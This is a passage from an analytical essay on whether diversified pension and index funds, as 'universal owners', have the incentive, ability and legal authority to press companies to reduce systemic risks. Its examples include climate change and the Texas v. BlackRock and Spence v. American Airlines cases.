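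Small farms are Tallarita's clearest example. Smallholders grow 90% of Nigeria's rice, wheat, cocoa, cotton and other food crops, and no stock index includes them. Tallarita slightly overstates his point when he says index funds have no exposure to these farmers' losses, since a chocolate maker pays more for cocoa after a failed harvest. But the chocolate maker can buy elsewhere or raise its prices, while the farmer may lose a year's income.

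### Where the companies earn their money

Tallarita also measured where index funds' portfolio companies do business. He took BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. Together they managed $1.4 trillion in 2022. He then traced the revenues of the companies they held:

| Region | World population | World output | Portfolio revenues |
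| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America and Europe | 14% | 51% | 66% |
| China | 18% | 17% | 12% |
| India | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Africa and the Middle East | 26% | 7% | 3% |
| Latin America | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Rest of the world | 15% | 16% | 14% |

India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but provide only 8% of the portfolio's revenues. Their share is below 3% when each company is assigned to the country where it is incorporated. Revenue is the fairer measure, because an American company with customers in Mumbai is harmed when Mumbai floods.

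A true universal owner would look similar to the thirty funds, even though most of them hold only American shares. The fund in Tallarita's sample that tracks a standard global share index gets 9% of its revenues from the same regions. The bias comes mostly from which companies in the world have listed shares.

This matters because poor countries are more vulnerable to climate change. To estimate by how much, Tallarita compared the BlackRock funds with an imaginary fund whose revenues follow world output. The calculation amounts to

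$$\text{relative exposure} = \sum_{r} d_r \,\frac{p_r}{g_r} ,$$

where $d_r$ is region $r$'s share of the world's climate damage, $p_r$ its share of the portfolio's revenues and $g_r$ its share of world output. India, for instance, provides about 1% of revenues and 3% of output, so the funds bear roughly a third as much of India's damage as the imaginary fund would. Adding up all countries, Tallarita found that the funds bear less than half as much of the world's damage.

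That result depends heavily on the estimates of $d_r$, which Tallarita took from the economist Richard Tol. Tol puts 30% of the damage in Africa, 24% in India and less than 1% in the United States. William Nordhaus's estimates, which Tallarita also reports, put 3% in Africa, 9% in India and 15% in the United States. With Nordhaus's figures, Africa's share of the damage is about the same as its share of world output, and the geographic gap would be much smaller. Rich countries will also experience much of climate change as spending on adaptation, and poor countries as deaths. Estimates in money miss the harm of those deaths, which all of these authors would recognise, and a death with little effect on company revenues hardly appears in a portfolio.

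### A trillion dollars in 2150

Even an investor that bore its full share of the damage would give less weight than society would to damage in the distant future. Economists compare money at different dates with a discount rate. At 2% a year, $102 next year is worth $100 today. Most experts on the subject favour a rate between 1% and 3% for public decisions about climate change. Investors tend to discount companies' future profits at a higher rate, roughly the 7% a year that shares have returned after inflation.

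Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could help to bring about a benefit of $1 trillion, spread across the market, in 2150. Its portion is $10 billion. Seen from 2023, 127 years earlier, the most that the fund should pay is

$$\frac{\text{10 billion dollars}}{(1+r)^{127}} .$$

At a discount rate $r$ of 2%, that comes to about $809 million. At 7% it is about $2 million. The same formula shows how quickly the gap opens up as the benefit moves further away:

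| Year of the benefit | Most the fund would pay at 2% | Most the fund would pay at 7% | Second figure as a share of the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2035 | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion | 56% |
| 2050 | $5.9 billion | $1.6 billion | 27% |
| 2100 | $2.2 billion | $55 million | 2.5% |
| 2150 | $809 million | $2 million | 0.2% |

Discounting is a fairly minor problem when a danger is ten or fifteen years away, but it removes nearly all of an investor's financial interest in preventing one in the next century.

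There is a case for the 7% rate beyond short-sightedness. If a fund really could earn 7% a year for 127 years, the $2 million would grow to about $10 billion by 2150, and a trustee who spent $809 million for the same result would have wasted most of it. No current member will be alive then, so current members gain from a safer 2150 only if later buyers will pay more for the shares the fund holds because of it.

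The weak point in the example is the 7% discount rate. Tallarita admits that the rate the market applies to the benefits of preventing climate damage is hard to measure and may be much lower. Part of the 7% is a reward for holding shares that fall in bad times. Preventing climate damage would probably bring the largest benefits in bad times, which makes it more like insurance, and people accept low returns on insurance. At 4%, the fund would pay up to $69 million, which is 37 times as much as at 7% but less than a tenth of the figure at 2%.

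### Harms that raise profits

All of these gaps shrink $\varphi$ without making it negative. Falling wages can make it negative, because pay is income to workers and a cost to companies. Suppose the companies in a portfolio together cut pay by $100 billion a year. Their workers then spend less, and the lost sales reduce the companies' profits by $30 billion. Workers lose $100 billion and profits rise by a net $70 billion, so $\varphi$ is −0.7. An owner who looked only at the portfolio would welcome the pay cut. (AI that replaced paid work could have a similar effect.) If sales fell far enough, or if many workers defaulted on their mortgages, profits might fall too, so the sign of $\varphi$ depends on how the rest of the economy responds.

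Diversified shareholders favour focused companies, which creates a milder version of the same conflict. A company with several lines of business can use profits from one to cover losses in another and move staff between them, but a focused company cannot. Gordon adds that managers receive shares as part of their pay and may even profit if the share price rises after layoffs, whereas employees rarely get anything for the extra risk.

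The political backlash that Gordon fears gives the investor a reason to prevent widespread resentment, but not to care about the workers' losses for their own sake. If the workers were too few or too weak to cause a backlash, that reason would disappear, even though their losses would be just as large.

A portfolio can also undercount the cost of preventing a harm. If oil companies cut production, the price of oil rises and drivers pay more. Gordon accepts that such stewardship may restrict output and raise prices. The higher prices offset some of the oil companies' losses, so $L$, which includes only what the companies lose, may be much smaller than the cost to society. A universal owner could then favour a cut that does more harm than good, though the gaps between its costs and society's will more often make it do too little.

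### Members who also have jobs

Gordon warns that the people behind a portfolio "may have interests apart from their portfolios". Wages are one such interest. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and has $60,000 in shares through her pension. If a general fall in pay cuts her salary by 5% and raises share prices by 10%, she gains $6,000 once but loses $2,500 every year. By the third year she is worse off, even though her pension fund would have reported an excellent result.

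His other caveat is that a small part of the population owns most of the shares, and he cites a 2020 note by Federal Reserve economists that found American share ownership highly concentrated among the wealthiest households. Maximising the value of the market therefore weights people by their holdings. Someone with $1 million in shares counts as much as 2,000 people with $500 each, and people without shares are not counted at all.

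The skew is a serious problem for anyone who treats the value of the market as a measure of social welfare. It is less of a problem for the trustees of a particular pension fund, who owe their duties to its members and not to the public. Those members may be nurses or teachers with fairly similar savings. The trustees' difficulty is that a member also depends on her wages, her health and the place where she lives. A severe climate or banking crisis would threaten most of these at once, so she and her fund would both have an interest in preventing it, but their interests may conflict over wages.

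### Whether partial exposure is enough

Defenders of universal ownership can accept nearly all of this. Gordon expects a fund's efforts to be "directionally correct but insufficient", and he thinks investors' interests still overlap meaningfully with society's on some of the hardest problems. He illustrates the shortfall with Condon's calculation about BlackRock and the oil companies, in which the portfolio gained $3.4 billion while the social value of the same cut in emissions was $913 billion. Part of that difference arises because BlackRock's clients own only a fraction of each company, and other shareholders would gain too. Gordon concludes that investors cannot replace governments, but this does not mean they have no reason to act.

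The defence is actually better than "insufficient" suggests, because the cheapest ways to reduce a harm usually come first. Suppose that each further tonne of pollution costs more to prevent than the last, with the cost rising in a straight line from zero. Society should keep going until preventing one more tonne costs as much as the harm it does. A universal owner stops when the cost reaches $\varphi$ times the harm, so it prevents only a fraction $\varphi$ of the ideal amount. But the tonnes it leaves out are the expensive ones, where society had least to gain. As a share of the greatest possible net benefit to society, it achieves

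$$2\varphi - \varphi^2 .$$

An investor that bears a share $\varphi$ of the harm would want 19% of the available good done if $\varphi$ is 0.1, and 51% if it is 0.3. This assumes that the companies bear the whole cost and that the investor can get them to act.

The size of a harm also strengthens the case for preventing it. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm and only 5% of it would fall on the portfolio, preventing the disaster would be worth $500 billion to the portfolio's owner. Many precautions would cost far less. The defenders are therefore right that partial exposure can justify action against 3°C of warming or a collapse of the banking system.

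Tallarita worries that people who rely on index funds to deal with climate change may be less willing to support costly regulation. He raises this as a possibility and has not measured it. If it is true, even well-chosen action by investors could leave society worse off. This is an argument against relying on investors, but it does not show that a pension fund would lose by acting.

A harder problem for the defence is how much of a large disaster an investor bears in the long run. The American stock market lost about half its value in the 2008 crisis, but Gordon notes that it later recovered fully and kept rising. Many people who lost jobs and careers did not recover in the same way. Patient funds, the investors the theory is meant to describe, got their money back if they did not need to sell at the bottom. They had a smaller stake in preventing the crisis than the fall in share prices suggests,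 though a fund that had to sell shares to pay pensions in early 2009 had a larger stake.

The appeal to size also works only when $\varphi$ is positive. A bigger flood does more damage to a portfolio, but a bigger fall in wages may increase profits, at least until customers can no longer afford to buy as much or voters demand change.

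## Whether investors can change what companies do

A universal owner would gain a great deal if someone prevented 3°C of warming or a banking collapse, but its trustees have a reason to act only if they can help. Gosling's efficacy test asks for evidence that investors have the tools to reduce a risk without exposing their clients to excessive costs. For climate change, he breaks this into three steps. The investor must do something that affects a company, the company's managers must respond by cutting emissions, and other people's reactions must not undo the cut. He concludes that investors rarely, if ever, achieve all three.

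The chain complicates the owner's sum. So far a campaign paid if $s(B-L) > C$, meaning that the owner's share of the other companies' benefit, less the target's loss, exceeded the cost of acting. That assumed the campaign would work. Let $p$ be the chance that the company complies, and $\ell$ the fraction of the benefit that other companies' reactions cancel. The campaign is then worth trying if

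$$p\,s\,\big[(1-\ell)B - L\big] > C .$$

If the company refuses, the owner loses only what it spent on the campaign. If the company complies and its rivals cancel the benefit, the owner also bears its share of $L$, so it ends up worse off than if the campaign had failed.

### If Exxon pumps less

Economists call this kind of cancelling leakage. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, apply it to Condon's calculation, in which BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on Exxon and Chevron and gains $9.7 billion on the rest of its portfolio. Leakage would shrink the gain and leave the loss the same:

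| Share of the benefit lost to leakage | BlackRock's gain elsewhere | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $9.7 billion | +$3.4 billion |
| 20% | $7.8 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| 35% | $6.3 billion | about zero |
| 50% | $4.9 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 100% | nothing | −$6.3 billion |

Kahan and Rock cite a study of US fossil-fuel leasing that estimated substitution at around 50%. If that figure applied to Exxon and Chevron, BlackRock would lose money.

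How much of Exxon's cut leaks to other producers depends on how Exxon makes it. Exxon could sell oil fields, as Shell did when it sold its Permian Basin business to ConocoPhillips. Exxon's own emissions would then fall, but the buyer would pump the same oil, perhaps less carefully. Or Exxon could keep the fields and pump less from them. Other producers could then profitably pump more, and universal owners have no influence over many of them. Governments own some of the largest, such as Saudi Aramco, and about 9,000 independent producers account for 83% of American oil. If Exxon's fields are cheaper to run than theirs, the oil price has to rise before they pump more, and they replace only part of what Exxon gave up. But Saudi Arabia might choose to replace all of it at the old price.

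Exxon could also use less energy to produce the same amount of oil, which would leave no lost output for its rivals to replace, at least in the short run. The easiest cuts for an investor to support are those that cost the company nothing. Kahan and Rock calculate that if Exxon could drop some projects that barely break even and cut its emissions by 4%, BlackRock's other holdings would gain $970 million. Nobody would need to predict how Saudi Arabia would respond. They add that such cuts can address only a small part of the problem.

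Rick Alexander, founder of The Shareholder Commons, which promotes this kind of stewardship, responds to the leakage problem in a passage that Kahan and Rock quote. He argues that if competitors take advantage of a company that behaves responsibly, the universal owner's *relative* returns are safe, because other universal owners hold much the same shares. That should reassure an asset manager whose clients compare it with its rivals, but it is much less help to a pension fund, which has to pay its members out of what it actually earns.

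Leakage is probably a smaller problem in Gordon's example of the bank and the activist. If one giant bank turns down a gamble, smaller firms may take it instead, but they are less likely to bring down the rest of the market unless they all fail together. The index fund's task is also easier because it only has to vote against the activist's plan, whereas Condon's investor has to make two companies change course.

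### Who pays for the campaign

If an investor with 4% of every company spends $1 million on a campaign that raises the companies' combined value by $50 million, it gets $2 million back, while the other shareholders gain $48 million without paying anything. Each large investor therefore has a reason to wait for another to act. This free riding means investors will do too little even when all of them would gain.

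Asset managers have an even weaker incentive, because the gains belong to their clients. Kahan and Rock point out that a firm like BlackRock benefits only through its fees, which rise with the value of the portfolio. If it charged 0.05% a year, Condon's net gain of $3.4 billion would bring it $1.7 million a year, and it would have to pay for the campaign from that. The campaign would not attract new clients either, because rival funds tracking the same index would rise just as much. Kahan and Rock still think that the sums are large enough to matter, and that universal owners have a much stronger incentive to restrain such harms than the managers of the company that causes them. A pension fund keeps the whole gain on its shares for its members, but it usually owns far fewer shares in each company than BlackRock votes for its clients.

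However much they invest, index funds can ask for changes but cannot insist on them at a company where a family, founder or government holds most of the votes. The same is true at some AI developers. Gosling reports that Tallarita, like Kahan and Rock, stresses how much of the climate problem comes from private and state-owned companies, in which index funds mostly own no shares.

### What votes, meetings and sales have achieved

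The most encouraging evidence comes from *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar and colleagues, 2021), which used data on which companies the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had engaged with, meaning raised concerns with directly. The three managers focused on large, high-emitting companies in which they held big stakes. Among companies in a major world share index, those in which the three owned more went on to emit less. This pattern grew stronger in later years, after the managers had publicly committed to environmental goals.

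This is an association, and there are other ways to explain it. The Big Three may own more of the kind of company that was going to cut its emissions anyway. Company-level emissions data also cannot show whether emissions have leaked to other companies, because a company that sells a coal mine reports lower emissions even if the new owner digs just as much coal.

*BlackRock vs Norway Fund at Shareholder Meetings* (Brière, Pouget and Ureche-Rangau, 2018) compared how two investors with very broad holdings voted on harms that companies do to others. NBIM, which manages the Norwegian fund, was more willing than BlackRock to oppose a company's managers on these issues. This suggests that broad ownership alone does not determine how an investor behaves. The difference fits Gosling's focus on asset owners rather than managers, though NBIM also answers to a Norwegian public that may care about these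 harms for their own sake.

The best-known campaign took place at Exxon in 2021. Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund, owned about 0.02% of the company, so it could expect to gain only about $200 for every $1 million it added to Exxon's value. It still won three of the twelve board seats, because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street voted for some of its candidates. This shows that a small investor can start a campaign and rely on large ones for the votes, which partly solves the free-rider problem. But Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon was endangering its *own* future profits, and did not ask shareholders to sacrifice Exxon for their other holdings. Kahan and Rock expect universal owners, if they act at all, to do so "under the cloak of promoting single firm value". The new directors also did not turn Exxon away from oil, and in 2024 the company bought Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale producer,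 for about $60 billion.

Investors who are free to sell their shares can also put pressure on a polluter by avoiding it. If enough of them do, its share price falls and it has to offer investors a higher return, which makes new projects harder to justify. Gosling's review of the research suggests that this might raise the return shareholders demand by up to 0.5 to 2 percentage points, and the interest rate on debt by about 0.2 points, though the evidence is mixed. Managers may hardly notice such changes. Gormsen and Huber found that over 60% of them left the rate they use to judge investments unchanged for as long as five years, even as interest rates moved. Lou and Wang studied companies whose shares came under pressure because savers were leaving certain mutual funds, and found that the hardest-hit companies cut their investment by only about 4%. Hartzmark and Shue warn that a polluter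 short of money may drop its cleaner projects first.

Refusing to lend seems to work better than selling shares. Green and Vallee studied banks that had restricted loans to coal companies. Companies that relied on these banks borrowed less and shrank, and power companies that did so closed coal plants at a 41% higher rate. Gosling notes that Green and Vallee do not give the normal rate of closure, so it is hard to tell how many plants this involved. Coal companies need a lot of capital and depend on groups of banks to provide it. An index fund that buys existing shares from other investors gives the company no money, so it has no funding to withhold.

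This evidence suggests that investors can sometimes move a company in a direction its managers already find tolerable. There is little sign that they can make a profitable company shrink for the benefit of the rest of their portfolio, which Condon's example requires.

### Acting together

Most of these obstacles look smaller if investors cooperate. They can share the cost of a campaign, and together they may have enough votes to replace a board. They can also reduce leakage by pressing every company in an industry at once, so that no rival they own takes over the business another gives up. Climate Action 100+, which investors formed to press the world's heaviest emitters, takes roughly this approach.

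If large shareholders persuade all coal producers to cut output, the price of coal rises, as it would if the producers had formed a cartel. The better investors prevent leakage, in which other producers make up for the cuts, the more their campaign looks like an agreement to restrict output.

Competition lawyers were already worried about common ownership, in which the same investors own competing companies. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that ticket prices on US air routes rose with the overlap in the airlines' shareholders. Other economists have disputed how general the effect is, and Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2020) found no robust link between common ownership and prices or profits across industries. Kahan and Rock mention later work by Azar and Vives, who attribute the original airline results to investors *less* diversified than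 universal owners. That makes some sense, because an investor who owns the whole market also owns companies that buy a lot of plane tickets.

Gordon replies that consumers also gain when systematic risk falls. Kahan and Rock likewise think investors run less legal risk when pressing companies to cut pollution than when pressing airlines to cut capacity, but they acknowledge that a court may struggle to tell the two apart. If an asset manager asks oil companies to produce less, it may be trying to protect the climate or to raise the industry's profits, and the price of petrol goes up either way. Gordon's argument works well for banks, where the aim is to prevent a crash. It works less well for fuel, because customers pay more now for a benefit that arrives decades later and goes mostly to other people.

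American rules on disclosure, trading and mergers also make it harder for investors to cooperate. Kahan and Rock imagine BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street agreeing to elect new boards at Exxon and Chevron. The three would have to disclose their holdings and plans jointly, and update the disclosure whenever these changed. They would probably have to give up any profit on Exxon or Chevron shares that they bought and sold within six months. This would be a serious burden for index funds, which trade whenever clients add or withdraw money. They would also need clearance under merger law before buying more of either company. Kahan and Rock conclude that the legal risk grows as investors become more effective at constraining companies together.

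### Texas v. BlackRock

A lawsuit over coal is now testing how much investors can legally influence companies. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the Big Three in a federal court in Texas. According to NTD's *Vanguard, World's 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States* (2026), the states alleged that the three managers together owned 30% of Peabody Energy, 34% of Arch Resources and similar stakes in several other coal companies. The states argue that the managers broke the Clayton Act, which forbids using shares to lessen competition substantially, and the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade.

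In May 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission supported the states. They accepted that competition law allows passive investing and shareholder advocacy for better governance, but said this case was about the coordinated use of shareholdings to distort output and prices.

The judge, Jeremy Kernodle, let most of the case go ahead in August 2025. At that stage a court asks only whether the claims are plausible if the alleged facts are true. According to the summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, he thought it relevant that the managers had joined Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative at around the same time, had publicly committed to using their shares to reduce emissions, and had voted against coal companies' directors for disclosing too little about climate risk. He also cited the managers' "shared moral imperative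 to combat climate change" as a sign that they might have made an agreement.

That last inference is a problem for universal owners. Investors with nearly the same portfolio have nearly the same financial interests, so they would probably vote alike without ever speaking to each other. But each also has a reason to free ride on the others' work, so if they all put effort into the same campaign, a court may reasonably wonder whether they had agreed to.

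BlackRock answered that coal output fell because power stations wanted less coal. S&P Global's *Complex market factors glossed over in 11-state suit against coal investors* (2025) also attributed the constraints on production to wider economic and logistical forces. American output peaked at more than a billion tons in 2008 and had fallen to 465 million by 2024, and the decline began about a decade before the years in dispute, 2019 to 2022. If BlackRock is right, part of the reason it did nothing illegal is that its pressure had little effect. The states need to prove that investors can change what an industry produces, so a ruling against the asset managers would be some of the best evidence yet that investors can do so.

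Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million, a trivial amount for a firm of its size, and to restrict its behaviour for five years. For its American funds, it will not press any company to take particular steps to cut carbon emissions or try to influence a company by threatening to sell its shares. It is also leaving the PRI. The settlement requires Vanguard to vote and engage solely for "the best long-term investment returns for investors in each fund". The words "each fund" matter because an action that helps one of a manager's funds may hurt another.

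BlackRock and State Street were still fighting the case in May 2026. According to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, they were asking the judge to narrow it, arguing that too many other markets and companies stood between their investments and households' electricity bills. The court was aiming for a trial in 2028. Until then, nobody can be sure where lawful engagement ends, and a cautious trustee will probably avoid anything close to the limit. Disclosure was once the least controversial thing an investor could ask for, but demands for it are now part of the evidence, though the judge questioned at a hearing in June 2025 whether they were enough to support the case.

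### Who elected BlackRock?

Some critics would object to these campaigns even if they were lawful and worked. How quickly coal mines close affects miners, electricity customers and whole towns, none of whom chose Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, to decide it. Condon raises this worry about her own proposal. Dorothy Lund, whose work Gosling discusses, says the Big Three are moving into "private regulation" and points out that their clients are wealthier than the public. Gosling adds that investors cannot tax or compensate people, so they could not share out the costs of a rapid transition fairly even if they brought it about.

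A common reply is that investors cannot avoid using power, because they own the votes and a fund that always supports a company's managers is also making a choice. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants asset managers to stay neutral, but it is a better defense of voting on someone else's proposal than of campaigning to replace a board.

Another reply is to give the votes back to investors. Vanguard has let investors in some of its index funds choose among voting policies since 2023, and State Street offers a similar choice. This would make the votes more representative of the people whose money is at stake. But people without savings would still have no say, and stewardship might weaken, because a large manager's influence comes from casting so many votes at once. Pension funds have a better claim to legitimacy because their trustees answer to a defined group of members, who in some funds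 elect a few of the trustees.

Elected politicians can also push back. Texas passed a law in 2021 that banned state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels, and kept BlackRock on a blacklist until the summer of 2025. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the firm won back the state's Republican leaders. BlackRock invested in data centres and the gas plants that power them, and in May 2026 its chief executive joined the governor to announce a $30 million gift to train electricians. The legitimacy objection is strongest against investors powerful enough to override elected governments, but BlackRock gave way to one. Its retreat weakens the fear that asset managers can impose policies on an unwilling public, and supports Lund's argument that managers who want to please their clients will not move far ahead of clients or governments.

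### One company at a time, or a rule for all of them

A law can bind all the companies in a country, including the private ones that index funds do not own. If every oil producer has to pay the same carbon tax, no domestic rival gains an advantage over Exxon, so leakage occurs only across borders. Directors must comply with the law, so they don't have to choose between their own company and their shareholders' other holdings. Legislators make the final decision, and they can compensate those who lose from it.

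Gosling therefore puts more weight on what other researchers call field building, which means changing the conditions in which companies operate. Investors can set voluntary standards, share expertise with other shareholders and support new regulation. He recommends that they speak to governments directly and press companies to stop lobbying against climate policies the companies claim to support. The second request seems especially promising because a company gives up little by agreeing, leaves no business for a rival to take over, and removes some of the opposition to a rule that would bind everyone. He also supports engagement with companies, as long as investors ask for changes consistent with the company's financial success.

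An investor that lobbies for a law can rarely show that it made a difference. If the law would add $1 billion to the value of a fund's portfolio, raising the chance that it passes by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 million. A fund could easily spend less than that on a good submission to a parliamentary committee. But no study could detect such a small change in the odds, and the efficacy test requires evidence. Free riding is also still a problem, since every investor benefits from the law whether or not it lobbied. And a company that stands to lose $5 billion will fight harder than a thousand funds that each stand to gain $10 million, even though the funds together have twice as much at stake.

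Trustees can reasonably accept weaker evidence for cheap and reversible steps than for expensive ones. Writing to a regulator or voting for disclosure costs a fund very little, even if it achieves nothing. Forcing an oil company to cut production by 40% could cost its shareholders billions, and they would bear that loss even if other producers replaced every barrel.

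## Whether the law permits or requires trustees to act on systemic risk

Trustees need legal authority even for a cheap step, such as writing to a regulator about bank lending, because it uses members' money. Supporters of universal ownership make three claims about the law. The first is that a trustee *may* consider systemic risk when she invests and votes. The second is that she *must* consider it, so ignoring a serious risk would breach her duty. The third and most ambitious is that she must try to *reduce* the risk by pressing companies or governments to change. Lawmakers and courts have mostly accepted that trustees may consider systemic risk for financial reasons, though American critics read this permission narrowly. Some countries have moved towards a duty to consider particular risks, especially climate change, but hardly any legal authority supports a duty to reduce them.

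### What ERISA allows

ERISA, the US law on private pension plans, requires fiduciaries to act "solely in the interest" of the plan's members and their beneficiaries. Their only aims must be to pay benefits and to cover the plan's reasonable costs. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that these benefits are financial, as the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas noted in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (2025), the main case on this subject. ERISA does not cover public funds such as CalPERS, which come under state law.

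Gordon argues that stewardship aimed at systematic risk needs no exception from this rule, because its purpose is a better risk-adjusted return for members. He adds that institutions already vote with the whole portfolio in mind. For example, most oppose classified boards, in which only some of the directors face election each year, at every company they own shares in. A few companies would probably do better with a classified board, but identifying them would cost more than it was worth. Gordon concludes that the law can't require shareholders to consider each company separately, since hardly any large investor does so.

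The comparison only partly supports his argument. An investor who opposes classified boards expects the policy to help the average company and accepts that it will be wrong for some, whereas an investor who asks an oil company to pump less expects that company to lose money.

Critics of ESG investing read the same statute more narrowly. The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, sided with them in 2020, under Donald Trump, when it told fiduciaries to focus on financial factors. It also required fiduciaries who left voting to an asset manager to monitor the votes and keep records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on the Exercise of Shareholder Rights*. The Biden administration declined to enforce these rules and in 2022 replaced them with a rule that permitted but did not require fiduciaries to weigh the economic effects of climate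 change and other ESG factors. An earlier draft had said that prudence "may often require" such an evaluation, but the department dropped those words from the final rule.

On November 23, 2026, the department proposed to reverse the policy again. *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026) reports that fiduciaries would have to act only to provide for members' retirement income and financial benefits, including when they vote or engage with companies. The proposal would remove the existing rule's mention of ESG factors, a tiebreaker that lets fiduciaries choose between two financially indistinguishable funds based on their social benefits, and a provision that lets employers consider what workers want. The public has 60 days to comment.

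Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, described the proposal as a ban on considering ESG factors. Almazora describes a narrower rule, under which a universal owner could probably still act. A trustee who votes for a safer bank because a crash would shrink members' pensions is thinking about retirement income. She doesn't need the tiebreaker, because she believes the safer bank is the better financial choice. She would need good records, though, because Almazora expects that employers who keep ESG funds will have to show they decided on risk and return alone.

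The department's opinion may also carry less weight now. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges decide for themselves what ERISA's loyalty standard means, and one has already interpreted it in a way that is hard to reconcile with Gordon's view.

### The American Airlines case

Bryan Spence, a pilot at American Airlines, sued the airline and the committee of executives that ran its 401(k) plans, in which each employee has an individual account. The plans held about $26 billion at the end of 2021. BlackRock managed their index funds and voted the shares. Spence argued that BlackRock was using those votes for social and political ends, most notably when it backed Engine No. 1's candidates for Exxon's board, and that the airline did nothing about it.

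Judge Reed O'Connor of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas tried the case without a jury and ruled in January 2025. He found that the airline had met its duty of prudence but breached its duty of loyalty.

A court judges a fiduciary's prudence by comparing its conduct with that of others in the same position. The airline's committee met at least quarterly, used an in-house team of analysts and hired Aon, a consultancy with more than 600 people researching investment managers. Spence couldn't name a fiduciary with a stricter process, or one that had dropped BlackRock over the Exxon vote to protect its members. Some Texas public funds had left BlackRock, but only to comply with a state law. O'Connor called this outcome shocking and blamed an "incestuous" industry in which the biggest firms set the standard for everyone.

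A court judges loyalty by a fiduciary's motive, not by what other fiduciaries do. BlackRock owned about 5% of the airline's shares and $400 million of its debt. The employee who supervised the plans' investment managers also managed the airline's own business with BlackRock. The treasurer, who sat on the committee, testified that the airline might lose access to billions of dollars in loans if it didn't signal that it was meeting ESG disclosure demands. Nobody questioned BlackRock about its votes before Spence sued. O'Connor concluded that the airline had let its own interests, and BlackRock's, affect how it ran the plans.

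Much of this is an ordinary conflict of interest, but O'Connor also rejected the reasoning behind universal ownership, apparently without considering it. He wrote that it makes no "rational economic sense" for a shareholder to encourage Exxon to undermine its own profits, and compared this to pressing Microsoft to sell less software. He judged the vote by its effect on Exxon and did not weigh its possible effect on the hundreds of other companies in the plans' index funds.

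That is the right test for an investor who owns only Exxon. But ERISA's loyalty rule concerns benefits to participants and does not mention any one company's profits, so Gordon's reading seems closer to the text.

O'Connor's definition of ESG investing leaves some room for that reading. In his example, an oil company pays for social programmes in a poor country where it has oil fields. If an investor likes this spending because it lowers the risk that the government will seize the fields, the purpose is financial, so O'Connor did not count it as ESG investing. He asked for sound analysis, and he found that BlackRock had never shown how its climate votes would benefit its clients. A trustee with a calculation like Condon's would be in a stronger position, though a sceptical judge could challenge its assumptions about leakage and discount rates.

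Mixed motives may cause a trustee more trouble. O'Connor counted a vote as ESG investing if it had any non-financial aim, even alongside a financial one. Yet under the precedent he applied, a fiduciary is disloyal only if outside interests *primarily* motivated the decision. A trustee who thinks a climate vote will protect both pensions and the planet might therefore fail O'Connor's test even though she meets the standard in the precedent.

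The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas set the remedy in September 2025, in its final judgment in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (2025). O'Connor awarded no damages, because Spence had not shown that the plans lost money, but he issued a permanent injunction. Exxon's shares had quickly recovered after the vote. The airline may not allow votes or other stewardship for non-financial ends that aren't in participants' best financial interest. It must appoint two independent committee members for five years and publish its managers' memberships of groups such as the PRI. The committee must also certify every year that the plans' managers pursue only objectives based on "provable financial performance" and vote solely to maximise the long-term returns of participants' investments.

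The wording about votes could suit a universal owner, since "participants' investments" can mean everything members own through the plan. The "provable" requirement is harder to meet, because nobody can prove that a bank's caution prevented a crisis.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026) describes the law on ESG factors in ERISA plans as still evolving. But the decision may influence other employers. Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits* (2025) concluded that critics of ESG can win changes to company policy in court even if they can't recover damages, so a cautious committee may well avoid the subject.

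### Where trustees must consider the risk

A duty to consider systemic risk follows fairly naturally from prudence. A careful investor would want to know about a danger that could cut members' pensions by a third, just as she would want to know about fraud at a company she owned.

In a 2014 report on the duties of people who invest for others, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded that trustees should take account of any factor that is financially material to an investment, including environmental and social ones. They may act on other concerns only if they have good reason to think that members share them and if the fund doesn't risk significant financial harm. A banking crisis or severe warming would be financially material, so trustees don't need to ask whether members care about it.

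Regulations under the Pension Schemes Act 2021 made part of this compulsory for climate change. Trustees of larger schemes must assess climate risks, test the scheme against different levels of warming and publish a report. They must also manage the effect of those risks on the scheme, but they don't have to make any company cut its emissions.

*Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), which campaigners for climate-conscious investing often cite, offers little guidance to pension trustees, because a pension scheme exists to pay pensions. The High Court allowed the trustees of two charities to exclude companies out of line with the Paris climate agreement from their investments, even though returns might suffer. It did so because investing in those companies conflicted with the charities' purposes, which included protecting the environment.

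In 2018, Mark McVeigh, a member of Australia's Retail Employees Superannuation Trust (REST) in his early twenties, sued the pension fund over how it managed and disclosed climate risk. He could not draw his savings until 2055. REST settled in November 2020, just before the trial, so the court did not rule on the fund's duty. The fund accepted that climate change was a "material, direct and current financial risk" to it and adopted a goal of net zero emissions for its portfolio by 2050. But a settlement sets no precedent, and funds often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

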